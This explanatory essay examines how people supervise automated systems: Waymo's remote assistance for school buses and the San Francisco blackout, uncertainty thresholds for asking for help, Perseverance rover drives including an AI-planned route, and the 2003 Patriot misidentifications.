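A second "No" from an assistant who makes independent mistakes would lower the probability from 16 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and the car could go. But two assistants who look at the same blocked view may make the same mistake, so the second answer would add very little evidence. A better second request would include a new picture, taken after the traffic has cleared, or a view from another camera. The car could also ask a more specific question, such as whether both stop arms are folded against the bus.

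Better still, the information could come from the bus, whose driver knows whether the signals are on. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from school buses. If buses also transmitted the state of their signals, a car would not need anyone to interpret its camera images, though it would still need a safe rule for when no message arrives.

Waiting also provides information, because the bus will eventually fold in its arms or drive away. It usually delays the traffic behind only briefly, so staying stopped is a good default. Waymo's recall fix follows similar reasoning, since it no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

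The default should change if waiting becomes dangerous. If the car is blocking an ambulance, for example, a needless wait might be 20 times as harmful as before. The threshold for going then rises to about 17 per cent, so a car with an estimate of 16 per cent could move slowly out of the way. Repeated questions also take up assistants' time, which can run short when many cars ask at once, as it did in the San Francisco blackout.

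### A rule for deciding when to ask

To avoid wasting assistants' time, software needs to decide which situations are uncertain enough to justify a question. One way is conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps every option it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied this method to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Its system, KnowNo, acts if one option remains and asks a person if several do.

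For a car that has stopped near a school bus, the rule could work like this:

1. Developers collect past encounters in which they know whether the signals were active. Suppose they have 99.
2. For each encounter, they record how much confidence the software gave to the correct answer.
3. They choose an error rate, such as 5 per cent, and take the fifth-lowest of these confidences as the threshold. With *n* encounters and an error rate of *ε*, the position in the list is *ε*(*n* + 1), rounded down. Here that is 0.05 × 100 = 5.
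4. In a new encounter, the software keeps every answer whose confidence is at or above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 8 per cent. A car that gives 90 per cent to "active" and 10 per cent to "inactive" keeps both answers, so it asks. A car that gives them 95 and 5 per cent keeps only "active" and waits without asking. Accepting more errors reduces the number of questions. If the developers accepted an error rate of 10 per cent instead, they would use the tenth-lowest confidence, which might be 15 per cent, and the first car would also wait without asking.

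If new encounters resemble the ones the developers collected, the answers kept will include the correct one at least 95 per cent of the time on average. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo consistently reached the success rates its users had chosen. It needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than methods without such a guarantee.

The guarantee holds only on average. A rule that is right 95 per cent of the time may do much worse in low sun. A software update can also change the confidences, so the developers would have to repeat the calculation after each one. Waymo's faulty release shows how much an update can change a car's behaviour around school buses.

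The basic rule also treats both mistakes as equally bad. To guard against the worse one, wrongly ruling out "active", developers could calculate a separate threshold from encounters in which the signals really were active. They could then limit this mistake to 1 per cent of such encounters. With that limit, they would need data from at least 99 such encounters before the software could rule out "active" at all.

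KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person asked for help answers correctly, so it does not cover the mistake in the Austin incident. If, for example, cars ask for help in 30 per cent of encounters and assistants answer 2 per cent of those questions wrongly, the error rate could rise by 0.6 percentage points, from 5 to 5.6 per cent. If assistants answer 20 per cent wrongly because the scenes are hard, the error rate could reach 11 per cent.

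A car could reduce this risk by treating the answer as further evidence and applying the rule again. After the first "No" in the example, the probabilities are 16 per cent for "active" and 84 per cent for "inactive". Both are above the 8 per cent threshold, so the car asks again. A second, independent "No" lowers "active" to 0.4 per cent. Only "inactive" is then above the threshold, so the car can go.

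The original guarantee would not cover this repeated version, because the developers set the threshold using the software's confidence alone. They would need to recalculate the threshold from past encounters that include the assistants' answers, both right and wrong. Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, so it should already have much of the data.

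## The San Francisco blackout: when every car asks at once

A remote assistant who can answer one car within seconds may keep others waiting for minutes if hundreds request help at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But requests for confirmation piled up, and some cars stood still in traffic until an assistant replied.

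Most of the times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The rest come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which describes text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble |
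| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own sites have power cuts |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Lurie texts that a Waymo is blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana texts that the places Lurie listed are clear |

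Lurie then asked whether the cars were off the roads completely. Waymo had suspended service two and a half hours earlier, but apparently nobody had made this clear to the mayor. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Lurie later said Waymo had taken its cars off the road at his request. The published messages don't give the time of that phone call, so it may have come after the suspension.

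Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the blacked-out area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news reports described this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says the total also includes stops for congestion and other causes unrelated to dark signals. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but that figure doesn't measure how long the cars had blocked the road.

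The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. SFCTA also says Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### Waymo's explanation and fix

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks an assistant to confirm that it may go and, unlike with most requests, waits for the answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when it was starting out, and the check had worked in smaller outages.

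Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in cars' questions about dark traffic signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

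An invented example shows why a message about the region can replace so many questions. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is out. The car always recognises a dead signal, but glare also makes one working signal in 1,000 look dead. When a signal looks dead, the probability that it really is dead is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 50 per cent

so asking is sensible. If the car learns that 90 per cent of the signals in the area are out, the same picture gives a probability of 99.99 per cent, and the car hardly needs an assistant.

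The message has to be current, though. If power returns and nobody updates the map, the cars' estimate will stay at 99.99 per cent when the true figure is back to 50 per cent. Every car in the area would share this error, and a car could pull out in front of drivers with a green light. Waymo hasn't published how it draws or removes these regions.

### The critics' case

Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher, called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Fortune reports that he thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that remote staff are there for when the system fails to respond properly. In iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness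 during crises*, she says the federal government should require companies to keep backup capacity.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check.

Riggs is probably right about dark signals, since the cars had already crossed thousands of them. An earthquake would raise other questions, such as whether a damaged bridge is safe, and a car may have no good way to answer them alone. The earthquake might also cut the cars' radio links. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that cars without a link could not receive help, however many assistants were on duty.

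The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo didn't stop sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too optimistic. Suspending service also removes transport when people may need it, and the city's trains and light rail were running reduced services. But Waymo could have stopped taking new passengers at 5 p.m. instead of 5:55 while finishing the trips under way, which would have left fewer cars on the road during the worst of the jam.

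### Why staffing averages mislead

Waymo's February 2026 average of one assistant for every 43 cars is useful only if cars need help at different times.

Suppose each of the 3,000 cars sends one question every half hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet then sends an average of 100 questions a minute, enough to keep 50 assistants busy. The 70 assistants on duty can answer 140 a minute. If the questions are independent, more than 140 would arrive in only about one minute in 16,000, or once every 11 days, and the assistants would usually clear the excess within the next minute.

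Now suppose a shared cause raises the rate to 200 a minute for half an hour. Sixty more questions arrive each minute than the assistants can clear, so at the end

60 × 30 = 1,800 questions are waiting

and a new one waits 1,800 ÷ 140, or about 13 minutes. A car that asks only five minutes into the surge already waits just over two minutes, which is long enough to count as one of the regulator's stoppages. When the rate drops back to 100 a minute, the assistants can clear only 40 waiting questions a minute, so the queue takes another 45 minutes to disappear.

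The delay also makes the questions go out of date. After 13 minutes, an assistant needs a new picture of the junction, because the traffic in the car's first one may have moved on.

These numbers are not an estimate of what happened in San Francisco. The 829 cars could not have had 1,800 questions waiting unless many had asked several at once. If every car had asked one question at the same moment, and each took 30 seconds to answer, 70 assistants would have answered them all within six minutes. If the cars made all 7,000 crossings between noon and the suspension, they averaged only about 20 a minute. At one question per crossing, that would have kept ten assistants busy.

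A simple shortage of assistants therefore doesn't fully explain the jam. Perhaps many of the questions arrived at once after sunset (about 5 p.m.), or took much longer than 30 seconds to answer. Cars in other cities were using the same pool of assistants, and Waymo hasn't disclosed how many were on duty that evening. Some cars may also have received an answer but had no room to move.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that poor management of the queue could have made the delays worse. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on the fifth car in a line while the first still can't move. The cars stuck behind a stopped car may also request help, which makes the queue longer.

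KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a San Francisco supervisor (an elected city legislator) objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. That is plausible, since the network adds only a tenth of a second of delay. A worldwide pool of assistants is also useful in a local emergency, because those who normally help cars in Phoenix can switch to San Francisco, though cars in Phoenix may then have to wait.

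### Ways to shorten the queue

The most obvious remedy is reserve staff. Answering 200 questions a minute takes 100 assistants, 30 more than in the example. If the extra 30 start work ten minutes into the surge, 600 questions are already waiting, and the delay stays at three minutes. The drawback is that the company must pay people who rarely have anything to do and who get little practice with live cars. Waymo told the March hearing that it could add assistants when demand rose, but would not give numbers.

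One answer can also serve many cars. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home. If requests always came in groups of five about the same junction, 40 answers a minute would be enough, but a wrong answer would affect five cars instead of one. Sharing answers also works only for questions that have the same answer for every car in the group, such as "Is this signal dead?", and not for questions like "Is it my turn to go?"

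With triage, the assistants answer the most urgent questions first, but the total number of questions stays the same. If one question in ten is urgent, 20 urgent questions arrive each minute, and the assistants can answer them almost immediately. They can then answer only 120 of the other 180 questions that arrive each minute, so by the end of the half hour the wait for a non-urgent question is 15 minutes instead of 13. Those two extra minutes are worth accepting to let a fire truck through, but the company has to know that the truck is there. On 20 December, the city's dispatchers knew where cars were blocking emergency crews but had trouble getting through to Waymo. Waymo has since created a triage system, according to SFCTA.

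A safe default would limit the harm done by a long wait. Smith argues that stopping in a lane of moving traffic should not qualify as a minimal risk condition. A car could pull over before requesting help, but it may find no space on a crowded street, and the passenger may end up far from their destination. Another default would let the car treat the intersection as a four-way stop after waiting for, say, a minute, but this would risk a crash that an assistant would have prevented.

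Waymo mainly chose to have its cars send fewer questions to the assistants. In the example, cutting questions by 30 per cent lowers the rate to 140 a minute, and no queue forms. This takes few resources and works even if the assistants are busy elsewhere. However, the cars lose a check that would sometimes have caught a mistake, and engineers can remove only the questions they anticipated.

### People at the scene

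Firefighters could call Waymo to ask for a stalled car to be moved, but the company didn't always answer, and its remote staff could not always move the car. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times during the blackout, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for delays both on the hotline and in assisting its cars. The staff who coordinate with emergency workers are among the 70 on duty, so the same event could overload both the remote help for cars and the hotline the city used to report that this help had failed.

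Emergency workers could also switch off a car's self-driving system and move the car themselves. Waymo knows of two cases that day, while its own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, implied at the hearing that city crews had moved many more. She complained that these crews were becoming "default roadside assistance". At one fire, a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with a Waymo that had entered an area closed to traffic.

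Firefighters could see what a car was blocking, but they couldn't tell the whole fleet to avoid the street. City agencies asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, but its representative would not commit to this at the hearing. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds. It also provides for orders that keep driverless cars out of emergency areas. These orders could help more than a faster hotline, because one message would reach every car without anyone having to report them one by one.

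Passengers had even less control. If the car can't continue, Waymo tells them to stay seated with their belts on, though they may get out. They can call support from the car's screen or the app, and support staff contact them when the software detects an interrupted trip. A passenger looking at a junction could easily have confirmed that the lights were out, but Waymo's account of passengers' options doesn't mention any way to answer the car's query.

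This lack of control can be frightening. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) recounts how two vandals attacked a car with a passenger inside one night in May. For about ten minutes, while the attackers smashed the windscreen, he could not sound the horn or get support staff to move the car. Giving passengers a horn button would be much less risky than letting them order a stopped car to move, because some would give that order when a pedestrian was in front of it.

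### Fireworks in July and floods in November

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the north of the city to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymos stopped in the jam that followed. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). The company confirmed that some cars ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow, but would not say how many.

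The cars made the jam worse, but they were not its only cause. The bridge was closed, and the city's transport agency admitted that its system could not handle so many people. Uber, which competes with Waymo, told the city that a few blocked roads had caused much of the trouble. Its data showed that 66 per cent of its drivers in the area were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 p.m., according to Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*. That figure does not show who caused the slow traffic.

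Nobody has established whether remote assistance failed that night. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) notes that many people reported losing mobile service. Koopman told the station that cars can't get help without a connection, and that Waymo has too few assistants to free 100 cars at once. He was describing possible problems, and Waymo has not confirmed either one. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the firefighters' union described a simpler chain reaction, in which the first Waymo in a long line doesn't know what to do and the cars behind it stop too.

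The floods of 18 November show more clearly what Waymo had and hadn't learned. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that the company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. But at about 10:20 a.m. a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Waymo suspended service around 11 a.m.

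*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a passenger across town had by then spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times when it reached flooded streets. He could no longer reach support and guessed that too many people were calling. Pulling over is a better default than stopping in a lane, but it made the trip very slow. Stopping short of the water was also better than driving into it, as Waymos had done in San Antonio earlier in the year because of a software fault.

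Neither event tested Waymo's fix for dark signals. Information about a power outage can help a car cross a junction more decisively, but it does not help the car judge the depth of water or get out of a traffic jam. The fix therefore addressed one cause of simultaneous stops and left others, as the critics had feared.

Waymo's decisions about when to pause have improved more broadly. Five days after the floods, it stopped service in advance because of a forecast of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. Pausing keeps cars from blocking flooded streets, but people who rely on them have to travel another way.

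A company would get less warning of an earthquake. Two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his co-author proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reports. Such an exercise could involve cutting the links to half the fleet, sending hundreds of requests at once and having a dispatcher call the hotline. Before any ambulance was stuck behind a robotaxi, the city would know how long the wait was.

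## Mars rovers: planning for a machine that cannot be reached in time

A Mars rover that stops doesn't block a street as a stalled robotaxi does, but the people responsible for it may not find out for hours. NASA's Perseverance, a six-wheeled rover the size of a car, has been exploring in and around Jezero Crater since February 2021. Its drivers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California send it a plan and learn afterwards how the plan went. In December 2025, they let a generative AI model lay out the route for two drives.

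### Why nobody can steer live

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to arrive. During the December drives the distance was 362 million kilometres, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, and the signal took 20 minutes. The robotaxi companies' networks delay signals by a fraction of a second.

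A driver who wanted to see every ten metres of ground before crossing it would wait 40 minutes for each new picture, 20 for the order to go out and 20 for the picture to come back. The 246-metre drive of 10 December, which took Perseverance two and a half hours, would have needed 24 such waits, or 16 hours, plus the time spent looking at the pictures.

Contact is also intermittent. The rover sends most of its data by UHF radio to spacecraft orbiting Mars, which relay it to Earth, but each spacecraft is overhead only briefly. A second antenna can send data directly to Earth, but very slowly. Both routes become unreliable when Mars passes behind the Sun. IFLScience reported in January 2026 that Perseverance had not moved for a month because sending commands was too risky.

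### One planning cycle

A cycle starts when data from the last drive reach Earth. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes JPL's robotic operations team, which has had up to 60 engineers. Some analyse what the rover sent, and others write its next commands.

| Who | Works from | Age of the data | Decides before the next contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers analysing the last drive | Positions, temperatures, motor currents, wheel slip | Hours or more | Whether the rover is healthy and where it ended up |
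| Scientists | Pictures from where the rover stopped | Hours or more | Which rocks to study and where to go next |
| Rover planners (the drivers) | The same pictures, plus orbital images and slope maps | Orbital data may be months old or older | Waypoints, forbidden areas, limits on tilt and slip |
| Engineers checking the plan | A simulation of the rover carrying out the commands | As old as the data behind it | Whether to send it |

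Nobody supervises the rover during the drive, because an order to turn would arrive 20 minutes late. The planners therefore have to make decisions in advance that supervisors of other systems could make when a problem arose, such as how much the wheels may slip before the rover should abandon the drive.

Scientists and engineers can disagree about what is worth trying. In March 2025 the scientists wanted the rover to grind a clean patch on a rock called Great Mountain. The engineers noted that the rock's surface was rougher than their guidelines allowed, but the team went ahead. The drill's supports slipped early on, and the rover stopped without making a patch. In July the scientists chose a rock so small that it was likely to turn under the drill. This time the engineers considered whether the attempt could damage the rover, and concluded that at worst it would make the rover stop. The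 rock shifted and the rover stopped, but by then it had ground a patch deep enough for the scientists to use.

A good way to decide with missing information is to ask whether a failure would cause damage or only delay. Nobody could know how the rock would move, but the engineers could work out how bad the result would be if it moved.

### What the rover decides

Perseverance now manages much of its own schedule. Planners on Earth cannot predict exactly how long an activity will take or how cold the rover will be, so they used to overestimate and add a margin, according to a NASA JPL overview. If an activity finished early, the rover sat idle. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that software called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule on the spot since 5 October 2023.

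The software reschedules when, for example, an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. To save computing time, it never removes an activity it has already scheduled to make room for another, so on some days people on Earth have to consider the order in which it will schedule them. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10 per cent. The rover has the actual durations and temperatures, which people on Earth could only forecast.

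The rover also finds its own way between waypoints. Its navigation software, AutoNav, photographs the terrain as the rover drives, builds a 3D map of hazards and picks a path. AutoNav can look up to 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*.

NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 per cent of its distance, compared with about 5 per cent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Maimone and colleagues found that, over the first 42 kilometres, the rover was free to steer around obstacles for 75 per cent of the distance and followed the path sent from Earth, whatever its cameras showed, for another 23 per cent. The 90 per cent therefore probably includes stretches where it mapped hazards but didn't act on the map.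 The 75 per cent is the better measure of how much of the driving the rover did itself, though even then people had usually chosen the waypoints.

Perseverance can choose some science targets too. Software called AEGIS, which the older rover Curiosity also uses, searches a new picture for rocks with features that scientists have specified and points an instrument at one of them. Without AEGIS, the instrument would have to wait until people had seen the new place. A poor choice wastes a measurement but doesn't endanger the rover.

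The rover's most important safety decision is when to stop. It compares successive pictures to measure how far it has moved. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover ten metres but the rover has moved only four, the slip is 60 per cent. The rover halts if the slip exceeds its limit.

This measurement succeeds 99.83 per cent of the time, but in late 2024 the rover reached 75 metres of ground so featureless that the measurement failed 34 times and halted two drives. For the third drive, the planners turned off the usual stop and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. Although switching off a protection because it keeps triggering is often a bad sign, the planners had a reason for the new limit. The rover is designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the ground had proved firm.

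### The drives of December 2025

JPL announced the two AI-planned drives in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Its engineers used Claude, an Anthropic model that can interpret images and text, to lay out waypoints.

The model received images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and slope data from digital elevation models, maps of the ground's height. The engineers also supplied data and experience from their years of driving rovers. According to NASA, the model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language.

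JPL then ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's software, to predict the rover's positions and to look for hazards along the route.

The drivers reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Where the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, ground-level pictures that the model had not seen showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that on 10 December they also planned the first stretch themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. The map includes "keep-in zones", the only areas where AutoNav was allowed to choose a path.

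Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. On the second drive, its actual path closely matched the planned one. The drivers could then replay the drive in a program that shows the paths AutoNav considered and helps them understand why it chose one over the others.

NASA's release overstates the model's independence. It says the route was made "without the input of human route planners", but the drivers set part of it and changed another part. It also says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, but they had ground-level pictures that the model lacked. Those pictures led to the one change that Anthropic describes.

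The drives show that a general-purpose model could produce a route that experts were willing to send after small corrections. They are weaker evidence that its routes are as good as a person's. There were only two drives, and AutoNav could steer around rocks that the plan had missed, so even a poor route might have succeeded. A fairer test would have people and the model plan the same drives, and have reviewers judge the plans without knowing which was which. The engineers estimate that the model will halve planning time.

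NASA does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive since. In August, Loupia (2026), in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, still described the route planner as a tool NASA was testing. In October, when the rover broke the record for distance driven on another world, at 45.22 kilometres, JPL credited AutoNav and waypoints selected by people.

### Why long gaps do little harm

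A remote assistant has seconds to tell a robotaxi whether a bus's signals are on, but rover planners can study an image for hours, ask a colleague and simulate a drive before sending the commands. If they are still unsure, they can command a shorter drive.

The mission team can also postpone work. When JPL finished new driving software in 2025, it could not test every feature, because engineers had taken motors from its test rover for another experiment. The mission installed the software in August but left the untested features switched off. In January of that year, wildfires near JPL had closed the laboratory and suspended operations for twelve days while the rover waited.

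The simulator helps because it tests the plan differently from a reviewer. A reviewer might find the model's route sensible and overlook a mistake in the commands. The simulator calculates what the rover would do if it followed those commands, so a wrong coordinate shows up as a simulated rover in the wrong place.

Stopping is usually safe as well. The mission's current extension runs from October 2026 to about the end of 2028, or roughly 800 Martian days. If an unnecessary stop costs one day and losing the rover costs all 800, stopping pays whenever the chance of loss is above

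1 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.13 per cent

so the rover should stop at quite faint signs of trouble. Some stops cost several days, which raises the threshold, but it remains very low.

On 30 October 2026, Perseverance's main computer stopped receiving the regular signal from the UHF radio, and the rover put itself into safe mode. David (2026), in *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity's Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues*, reports that the backup radio was producing only about half its expected power, so engineers shut both radios down and relied on the slow direct link to Earth. Wall (2026), in *Trouble at Mars*, wrote on 20 November that the team hoped to resume science by the end of the month. New pictures from the science cameras had begun to appear by 7 December, according to David (2026), in *Perseverance Mars Rover*. The rover survived for weeks with hardly any contact, but the mission lost the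 science it would have done in that time. Waiting would not have helped if the direct link had also failed.

### Errors that the checks could share

The simulator can only test a plan against the terrain it contains. NASA's release does not specify where that terrain came from. If it came from the same orbital elevation data that the model used, neither the plan nor the test would account for a hazard missing from those data.

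Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 plans cross a serious hazard and that the simulator catches 90 per cent of them, so two bad plans get through. If half of these hazards are missing from the terrain data that the model and the simulator share, the simulator misses all ten of those and one of the other ten, so 11 bad plans get through. Neither checking 500,000 variables instead of 50,000 nor having the model review its own route would reveal the ten missing hazards.

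Pictures from the ground are a better check because they come from another camera, much closer to the terrain. But they cover only the first part of a long drive well. Beyond that, the planners depend on the orbital data, and AutoNav must detect the terrain as the rover drives. JPL wants drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan, which would increase that dependence.

Such drives also require an accurate estimate of the rover's position. In February 2026 the rover twice used new software to locate itself by matching its pictures to an orbital map. The calculation runs on a commercial processor with faulty memory, so the rover repeats it and accepts a position only if two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. On the first occasion, one attempt failed a memory check and the next two agreed. Repeating the calculation is a sensible defence against memory errors, which are unlikely to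 corrupt two runs in the same way, but it would not reveal an error in the map. If the map were shifted by five metres, both runs could give a position five metres off.

Soft ground is even harder to plan for, because every check that relies on appearance can miss it. During the climb to the crater rim, the team expected an easy drive up a slope called Summerland Trail, which looked much like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. It was far looser, and drive after drive stopped because the wheels were slipping. The planners eventually found a way up along the northern side, where rocks showed through the surface.

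AutoNav would not have predicted this, since it assesses whether a path is safe from the shape of the ground. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) presents a dataset from about 500 Martian days of Perseverance's driving, including slip estimates, and a model trained on that data to estimate which terrain the rover can cross. The model could help, but because it learned from past drives, it may make the same mistake the people did if new ground looks familiar but behaves differently. The slip limit stopped the rover at Summerland Trail, but stopping helps only if the rover can still get out, and the rover Spirit never got out of the sand trap it drove into in 2009.

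People make the last check before a plan is sent to the rover, and the mission now has fewer people to do it. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, or 53.2 per cent of the robotic operations team, left in little more than a year, and that budget cuts let the mission replace only 40 per cent of them. This makes a model that halves planning time attractive. Anthropic lists less time spent on training as a benefit, but the drivers who adjusted the route between the sand ripples had learned to read such ground by planning routes themselves. Drivers who mostly approve a model's routes would get less of that practice, and people often check machine advice less carefully when it is usually right.

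## Military crews and machine identifications: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Minab strike of 2026

Rover planners can spend hours checking a route before sending a rover along it. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a US Patriot battery had about one minute to decide whether to fire at what their screen showed as a missile. They fired, but the target was a British Tornado, and both airmen aboard were killed. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

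A Patriot battery finds missiles and aircraft by radar and launches missiles at them. In 2003 its software classified what the radar detected using fixed rules that engineers had programmed, not machine learning. But like people who supervise learned systems, the crews had to decide how far to rely on a label without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent. The Patriot battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

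The software recognised such missiles by comparing an object's flight path and other features with a set of criteria. These were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles used worldwide, and the descending Tornado matched them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew's main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. The Tornado did not answer. The inquiry concluded that its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check for it. A power failure might have prevented that reply too, but the inquiry judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

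The Tornado's failure to reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so it could not independently confirm the label. This was a shared error, because one fault on the aircraft affected both the classification and the check.

Other units might have had better information, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links they lacked. According to the inquiry, a wider picture of the air traffic would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The airmen could have used a procedure for returning with failed IFF, but they did not know theirs had failed.

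The crew could also have waited, and the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or spotting false alarms. The rules of engagement also allowed the shot.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a separate US Central Command investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed the rules. A working IFF would have prevented the shot, but equipment fails in war, so a system that treats a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility needs another safeguard. The British inquiry is more useful for this reason, because its list of contributory factors includes the software's criteria, the rules, the training,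 the missing communications links, and flight routes that did not account for the batteries' positions.

### The F/A-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how commanders tried to get a second look before any launch after the Tornado's loss. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Units left the automatic mode on but switched their launchers to standby, so nothing could fire until somebody switched them back.

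On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who oversaw engagements from the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director had forgotten or never known, so the order led directly to a launch. The Patriot missile found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

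The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation, in which a battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery reported a missile heading for its position. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

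Hawley's account and Central Command's summary conflict on what created the track and on whether the command centre meant to fire. Hawley explains how a radar could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile, which Central Command left unexplained. Neither account includes the radar records that might settle the disagreement.

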